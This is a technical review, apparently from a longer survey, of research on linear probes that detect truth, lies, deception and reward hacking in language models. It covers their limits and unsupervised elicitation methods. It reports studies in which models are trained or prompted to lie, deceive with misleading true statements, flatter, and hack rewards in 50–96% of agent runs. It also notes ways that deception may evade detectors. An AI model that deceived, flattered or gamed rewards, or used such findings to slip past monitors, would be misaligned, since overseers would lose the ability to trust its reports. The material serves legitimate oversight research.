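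Sycophantic lying was easier to detect before *post-training*, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. With a stronger L2 penalty than in the main tests, probes trained on the four kinds of statement other than ethical ones scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the assistant versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why assistants flatter more than base models. The scores show only that the change and the increased flattery occur together. In the Qwen models, the change appeared only with the stronger penalty.

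### One direction or several?

A single probe trained on all the sets did well on each of them. One explanation is that the model has one general truth direction, which a probe trained on narrow data misses because something else in the data predicts the labels just as well. Another is that the model has several separate directions and the probe trained on all the sets combined them. The difference matters for a reporter because a general direction should also work on kinds of lies missing from the training data.

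A probe that succeeds on every training set may still fail on other kinds of statement. Suppose an activation contains three numbers, one for each of three kinds of statement. Each number is +1 for true statements of its kind, −1 for false ones, and 0 for statements of the other kinds. A probe that adds the three numbers classifies all three kinds perfectly, even though they share no representation of truth. If a fourth kind had its own separate number, the probe would do no better than chance on it.

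Transfer to kinds of statement left out of training is better evidence, and there is plenty of it for ordinary facts. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world, which it would not have done unless the two had something in common. Ying and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets held up well on new tasks.

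Ying and colleagues looked for separate directions by training a probe on all the sets, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what was left. They found five directions at right angles to one another that each worked well on every set. After removing these and others that several sets shared, they still found directions that worked well on one set but performed almost at chance on the rest. They use the term "spectrum" because they found both shared and set-specific directions.

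Ying and colleagues also compared the directions of probes trained on different sets. Ordinary angles were misleading: most pairs were nearly at right angles, including some that transferred almost perfectly. They got much better predictions by taking into account how the test activations vary, using the covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\frac{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

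This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for ordinary angles. But it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect there, a probe with similar scores must also do well. The measure restates the transfer result more than it explains it. It still gives a good reason not to conclude too much from right angles, including those that Poulis and colleagues found between prompts.

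On 1,024 factual questions, pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations along the directions for single sets raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average. Pushing them along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that the general direction is only a sum of narrower ones, and that the model uses only the narrower ones. But the effects are small, and the test included only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts.

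The expectation-inverted set is the hardest to reconcile with a single truth direction. The joint probe has to rate a true statement as honest in an ordinary prompt and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. A direction for literal truth can't do both, so the joint probe must be reading something that depends on the context. On present evidence, simple facts share a direction, while lies told under pressure or in character rely at least partly on other directions. The 0.74 in the base models suggests that sycophantic lying shares something with ordinary falsehood, but not enough for reliable detection. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

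### Probes for deception

Training a probe for deception requires examples of a model being dishonest, and an easy way to get them is to instruct the model to be dishonest. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe by contrasting honest and dishonest instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes this and similar designs, which pair the instructions with true scientific facts. The researchers know every label because they write the instructions. But the label records which instruction the model was given, and the sentence that follows may be true in both cases.

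Truth probes are intended for much broader use. They have been tested on a model that lies about insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on an evaluation, with the models writing their own replies. Such probes have transferred well to some of these scenarios, but probes from earlier work failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying in tests by Ying and colleagues. If a probe had learned to detect an instruction to be dishonest, it would give true and false statements in the expectation-inverted set similar scores, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5.

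Other researchers have obtained labels in different ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares eight linear probes and reports that they differ mainly in their training data. One is trained on 129,776 replies, with a truthful and a dishonest reply to each conversation. Another adds the question "Did you lie?" after the reply. Several were presented as deception detectors, although their labels mark lies rather than deception.

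Deception does not require lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag a seller who says that a car "passed its inspection last year" while knowing that the brakes have since failed, because the statement is true.

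Lies that a model has been trained to tell are also harder to detect than lies it has been prompted to tell. *Did you lie?* tests lie detectors on models of different sizes, including 13 reasoning models that its researchers trained to lie. The researchers checked each model's written reasoning for evidence that it believed the opposite of what it said, and found that most existing models trained to lie did not meet that standard. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lie came from training. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying. This limitation is serious because a model that had learned deception during training would be more like the trained liars than the prompted ones.

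### Probes for reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for instance by exploiting a bug in the program that grades the work. It does not have to involve a false statement, so a truth probe is the wrong tool for detecting it, but researchers can train a probe for reward hacking in the same way.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports such a probe. Goodfire examined three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. It defined reward hacking broadly, including copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently, and reasoning about hidden tests.

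The researchers found a direction by applying difference-in-means to simple synthetic examples of code, so they didn't need to catch and label real cheating. To check what the direction meant, they looked for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. These passages suggest that the direction is about gaming a measure, not just code. But the model was only reading, so they don't establish that the direction distinguishes cheating from reading about cheating. Goodfire provides more relevant evidence, reporting that its probes worked well beyond their training data and caught cases that a language model missed when it read the written reasoning.

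A monitor also has to keep working as the model changes. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model without any examples of the model's own hacking. Further training made hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor detected it in the later version. The classifiers in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, which estimate reward hacking token by token, also kept working on models fine-tuned with new mixtures of hacking and ordinary behaviour.

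Whether a probe is worth using depends on how hard the cheating is to see. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the reward checker. Linear probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks on the output, such as searching for particular strings. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment could not test whether probes would detect subtle ones that those checks miss.

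## Does a probe read what the model knows, or something that goes with it?

A probe trained on correct answers can use anything in the activations that correlates with those answers, which may or may not be the model's knowledge. On ordinary questions, the true answer is usually also the one the model believes, the one it is about to give and the one most people would accept. To tell which of these the probe reads, researchers have to test it on questions where they differ.

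### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that separates the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial. In this pair of trials, L stands for 0 and K for 1:

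| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, because the model should be honest on those. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial, so a probe trained to predict the prescribed answer would receive the same activations and labels as the truth probe and end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels *perfect aliasing*.

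On rival trials the two labels are always opposites. Each pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly by the secret bit, it ranks wrongly by the prescribed answer, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} .$$

A probe that scores 0.2 for the truth must score 0.8 for the prescribed answer, whatever the model is doing internally. A probe that had simply learned to read the prescribed answer would also score far below 0.5 for the truth, so such a score doesn't show that the model has hidden or erased the truth.

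Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs, ranking almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations. This *mixed-context fitting* helps because a probe that follows the prescribed answer no longer fits the training labels.

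The mixed probe is more than the ally probe with its sign reversed. The secret bit matches the prescribed answer for allies and is its opposite for rivals. Disc colour in Othello has the same structure. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role can reproduce the bit, so the activations must also hold it in some other form.

Perfect aliasing makes a reversal possible but not inevitable. In the models Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, the ally probes that reversed in late layers had scored 1.000 on rival trials at earlier layers. This fits what Mallen and colleagues found in their quirky models. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer every time, and their ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 at the last layer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also found that the same activations held information about both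 the correct option and the option the model would choose. Separate probes predicted each, often with over 90% accuracy.

The mixed probes may have scored perfectly by reading a stored copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit. They also had about 700 training examples, while the ally probes had about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare the two on equal amounts of data. The most important limit is that mixed fitting requires labelled cases of the model deceiving someone, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving anyone.

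Jayabahu addressed the first of these limits with a version in which the model must compute the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on Gemma was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the bit instead of copying it. However, no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

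### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or models must decide whether to train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 15 different instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing its weights. A *frozen* probe, trained on ally trials under one instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. Probes *refitted* to the ally trials under each instruction scored between 0.080 and 1.000.

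Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Since the frozen probe could still read the truth, the difference came from the probe, and the refitted probe's low score does not show that the instruction made the model stop representing the truth. The usual check, accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, could not have revealed this, because both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials.

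Frozen probes can mislead too. In Jayabahu's tests, mixed probes trained on the stated bit had AUROCs as low as 0.282 on the queue problems, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both makes sense, because a frozen probe tests whether an old direction still works and a refitted one tests whether any direction does. Further training of the model can also degrade a frozen probe, even when that training doesn't target the probe.

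### True answers and believed answers

Labels can also be a poor training target even when nobody is lying, because they record whether an answer is true, while a reporter is supposed to reveal what the model believes. If a model wrongly believes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, training penalises a probe for reporting that belief.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested how probes score answers when correctness and the model's own judgement conflict. Four models answered maths and film questions, then judged whether their answers were correct. Lu kept only the confident judgements and compared wrong answers that a model endorsed with right answers that it rejected. Lu trained difference-in-means probes on correctness alone in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers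 above the rejected right ones (AUROC for this ordering, 0.567 to 0.874).

This is a problem for detecting errors, but it may help with reading beliefs. However, Lu established the model's judgement by asking for it, so a probe that predicts what the model will say about its answer would give the same results. Such a probe would be useless on a model that lies about its judgements. Lu also selected questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

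The results in Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, are similarly ambiguous. They distinguished wrong answers that draw on a strong association, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, from wrong answers with little connection to the subject of the question. To tell them apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. On Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods separated the unconnected errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for the errors based on associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. But if a false association counts as a belief, a probe that rates it like a correct memory accurately reflects the model's state.

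### Training on what the model knows

One solution is to train the probe only where truth and belief probably match, which Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call *knowledge-aware probing* in *Inside-Out*. They describe how each of the two usual ways of collecting answers could go wrong. If researchers label whatever a model answers, most of the right answers will come from questions it knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe might then learn to recognise familiar questions, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. If researchers instead make up the wrong answers, these will often be unlikely text, and the probe might learn to measure likelihood.

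They therefore chose questions that the model answered correctly when it picked the most likely token at each step, and used that answer as the positive example. For the negative example, they sampled answers more randomly from the model until one was wrong. The model probably knows that the first answer is right and the second is wrong, so the labels should match its beliefs. To make lucky guesses rare, they asked only about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They did not test whether the usual training sets produce worse probes.

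Gekhman and colleagues also define how much a model knows about a question $q$, relative to some method $S$ of scoring answers. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. Then

$$K(q) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega} .$$

The model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its internal state gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities. In one example, Gemma 2 9B is asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58.

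| Answer | In fact | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
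| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and only the probe scores the right answer higher in all eight. Its scores are all below 0.5, so a threshold at 0.5 would have rejected all six answers.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions and 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe's $K$ was higher than the best output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, mostly because Llama was much better at judging answers than at producing them. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

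### How hidden is it?

The definition of hidden knowledge compares the probe with every possible score based on the model's output, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. They trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions and did not train the three scores on any labelled answers, so some of the gap between the probe and the scores may come from that training. The gap was also much smaller in the yes-or-no tests by Villuri and colleagues.

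When Villuri and colleagues had models write out logical conclusions, the gap disappeared. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. These models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to detect from the text. The answers in *Inside-Out* were short names, which leave fewer visible clues, but a similar text-only comparison would have strengthened the case for hidden knowledge.

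Probes are most useful when a model is confidently wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested them on the half of each dataset where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, which is full of common misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong. Two kinds of probe detected errors there better than the model's own confidence did, by a median of 0.18 and 0.30 AUROC, so they were not merely repeating that confidence.

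### Did the probe work out the answer itself?

A probe may also report something the model never worked out. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a powerful enough probe can recover anything that someone could compute from the model's input. Control tasks help to expose a probe that memorises its labels, and simple probes can compute less, but even a linear probe can combine separate pieces of information. Suppose a model's activations record a bridge's load, the strength of its steel and the thickness of its beams. A linear probe trained on bridges that stood or fell could use these three numbers to predict whether a new bridge is safe, even if the model never combined them. Even a correct prediction wouldn't show that the model was hiding a danger, because the probe could have combined the numbers itself.

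A useful check is to compare a probe with a similar predictor that sees only the model's input. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that probes on activations predicted hidden facts about games more accurately than the models' own statements did. A predictor given only the raw observations was nearly as accurate as the probes for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. It stayed near chance for the type of opponent and for the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. To predict those two, the probes must have used something the model computed.

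Another check is to remove information the model would need. Villuri and colleagues deleted the premises from their logic problems, leaving only the candidate conclusion. A probe still scored 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises, so how plausible the conclusion sounded accounted for much of its success. When the false conclusion used the same words with two roles swapped, the probe scored only 0.592 without the premises but still reached 0.915 with them. This larger gap is better evidence that the model had checked the logic.

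A third approach is to compare the probe with one trained on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes trained on another model's activations usually did about as well as those trained on the model's own. The probes may therefore have been reading how hard the question was, which any capable model can represent.

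However, models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide a real advantage. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage on factual questions, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, but had no advantage on maths problems. This makes sense if models differ partly in which facts they remember, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem.

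### When does a representation count as a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human belief don't work on language models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money, and the offer may give it no incentive to be accurate.

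*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right on questions the model should know. This criterion alone is too weak, because researchers can only test it on questions with settled answers, where "true", "true and easy to verify online" and "true and believed by most Westerners" all give the same labels.

*Coherence* means that the representation respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. If a model believes "Paris is in France", it should reject "Paris is not in France". Researchers can test this without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it can't be both even and odd. Many things other than the model's beliefs are coherent too, including what is true in some imaginary world.

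*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons, since a method that needs new labels for every subject can't reveal beliefs about subjects that have no labels. *Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend something else.

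All four criteria are matters of degree. A typical linear probe, trained on simple statements about cities, meets them unevenly:

| Criterion | How the probe does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | almost perfect on simple facts, much worse on hard questions |
| Coherence | can reverse on the word "not", though mixed training data and middle layers help |
| Uniformity | good across ordinary facts, poor for longer reasoning and for lies told to please someone |
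| Use | in some models, changing the direction changes "true" and "false" answers |

How coherent a probe's outputs need to be is debatable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in its probes' probabilities, and treats them as estimates of how strongly the activations support a statement, not as direct readings of a belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that aren't perfectly coherent as probabilities. People often do. But a probe that gets nearly every negated sentence backwards has a much bigger problem than slight inconsistency.

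The evidence that models use what probes read is limited, because the interventions that worked were mostly tested by having models label statements as true or false, which is a narrow use for a belief. In Jayabahu's game, the mixed probe read the secret bit perfectly from the trained Gemma model, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. The model must use the bit somehow, because it couldn't otherwise give rivals the wrong value every time, but it apparently doesn't use it along this direction at the layers tested. A probe can therefore read a fact that the model uses without finding what guides the model's answers.

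*Use* can also be tested without a probe, by looking only at the model's replies. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks a model many questions about the same case, for instance whether a patient has kidney disease, and checks whether one hidden number can predict all the replies. If it can, the model at least acts as though it has a belief. However, a model that lied consistently would seem to believe its lies.

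A representation could meet all four criteria without being the model's own belief. For example, a representation of what people generally believe, which a human simulator would read, would be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent and available for almost any subject. The model would probably also use it to predict what people write.

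## Do methods without labels do better?

The labels for a reporter usually come from people, who can't label the hardest questions. Where people keep making the same mistake, a reporter trained on their labels learns it too. *Unsupervised elicitation* tries to avoid both problems by relying on properties that true answers should have, such as not contradicting one another, rather than on labelled answers. On some standard tests, these methods do about as well as training on correct labels. They do much worse on tests that resemble the situations where people would need them, and the failure is hard to notice without labels.

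### Consistency instead of answers

The best-known method without labels is *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), by Burns and colleagues. It normalises the activations from contrast pairs by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a probability that the statement is true, using the same formula as logistic regression.

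Call the two probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. Nobody has to know which version is true, because exactly one of them is, so the probabilities should add up to 1. A consistency term penalises any departure from this:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 .$$

A useless probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this term perfectly. CCS therefore adds a confidence term, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0:

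$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

Training minimises the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the pairs. For some example probabilities, the loss works out as follows:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

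To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. The top row gives 0.85, which means "Yes", and the bottom row gives 0.15, which means "No". Both rows have the same loss, so training can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The probe should put this joint statement on the false side, which identifies that side, provided the model understands "and".

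Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "Yes", averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model's encoder, which processes the question, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, which generates the answer. The encoder seems to have retained the knowledge while the model's answers got worse. However, starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, so the cause may be the unusual prompt rather than the absurdity of the answers in it.

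### Planted features

CCS depends on the idea that few things other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-or-no property of a question can be. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be anything, such as having an even number of letters. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of

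$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0 + 0 ,$$

and no probe can do better than zero. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be turned into a classifier for any other property without changing its loss.

The theorems don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS could sort film reviews into positive and negative until the researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

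This is surprising because both halves of a contrast pair contain the same planted word, so a signal for the word alone would cancel out in the difference between them. The activations must therefore combine the planted word with the answer before it, and that combined signal was more prominent than the signal for whether the review was positive.

A more realistic version of the experiment described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have detected her opinion itself, because checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice would give the same result.

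That shortcut wasn't available in another test, where Alice never gave her opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies and the right answer for all others. Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments.

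Farquhar and colleagues expect cleverer consistency rules to have the same problem. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs are also mostly consistent. A method that selects only for consistency may therefore find a human simulator.

### What the contrast pairs contribute

*Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* (Emmons, 2023) argues that CCS owes most of its success to the contrast pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older technique, finds the direction along which data vary most. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two activations in each pair, it was about 97% as accurate as CCS, even though PCA has no explicit rule about logic.

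A short calculation explains the similarity. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores that a direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions. Normalisation makes both averages zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY] .$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore has much the same objective as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

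The pairs work because whatever the two versions share cancels out, leaving fewer features that a method could mistake for truth. Some still remain, as the "Banana" and "Shed" example showed.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take a different approach called *Internal Coherence Maximization*, or ICM. It doesn't read activations. It searches for a complete set of labels that the model finds coherent, then uses them to train the model itself. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

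$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D) .$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains all the others. The term $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. Without $I(D)$, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

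Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims about harmlessness:

| Claim | Best label |
|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | false |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | true |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | false |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | true |

The four claims can be labelled true or false in 16 ways. Each pair of opposites must have one true claim and one false one, which leaves four labellings. Two of these mix the standards, for example by favouring both honesty and hacking, so their labels predict each other poorly. The other two are exact opposites, and the model's understanding of "harmless" supports the one in the table. Unlike CCS, ICM therefore has a way to decide which side is true.

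Trying every combination is impossible for thousands of examples, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and asks the model for the most likely label given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

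Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. With the published settings, ICM has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 at the first step, and about a 21% chance at the thousandth.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with those labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
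| Is this maths solution right? (GSM8K) | correct | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | correct | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | one person's judgement | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | correct | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The best argument for giving up human labels comes from the blog posts. People guessed the gender of a post's author correctly only about 60% of the time, so training on their guesses would have left much of the model's ability unused.

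Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies without human judgements, trained a *reward model* on them to score replies, and trained the assistant to earn high scores. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. An earlier version of the paper from Anthropic reported a stronger result on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons.

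ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### How much of this is the search?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods do almost as well as ICM. Adding a few randomly labelled examples to the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. The random labels contain no information about the answers, so they must help by showing the model what kind of task it faces. *Bootstrapping*, which uses the model's predictions as examples in its next prompt, closed 83% to 100% of the gap when combined with a rule against contradictions.

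A more serious problem with the TruthfulQA result is that the 90.9% came from a method that wasn't entirely free of labels. The rule against contradictions relied on the true labels, because it required answers to the same question to have the same predicted label whenever they had the same true one. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Under the rule, a model that recognises London as wrong must also reject the other wrong answers, even if it is unsure about them.

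Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Someone without correct labels would not have known to stop the search when accuracy peaked.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats self-improvement methods such as ICM, bootstrapping and debate as ways to find the behaviour that is most likely as a whole under a pretrained model. If this is right, their results depend on how good the model's probabilities already are. A very coherent set of answers could still include a widespread misconception.

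### Three challenges

Most of these tests used convenient data, in which true and false examples were about equally common, every question had an answer, and no feature of the text was more prominent than its truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conditions one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared label-free methods with easy-to-hard generalisation on Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained as assistants.

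| Method | Training data | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | unlabelled hard questions | the model's predictions become examples in its next prompt |
| CCS | unlabelled hard questions | finds a consistent and confident direction |
| PCA | unlabelled hard questions | finds the direction along which the pairs differ most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | labelled easy statements | learns from statements that one number is larger than another |
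| Combined probe | both | adds the CCS loss on hard questions to the error on easy ones |
| Ensemble | hard questions, sometimes with easy labels | adds up the weighted scores of 128 or 256 probes |

The comparison is slightly biased towards the label-free probes, because the researchers used the true labels to decide which end of each label-free direction meant "true" and chose the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths questions.

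A method without labels may pick up on something more prominent than truth. In one test, methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths question. When the prompt added that a professor had given a particular answer, matching one of the two solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation or grammar.

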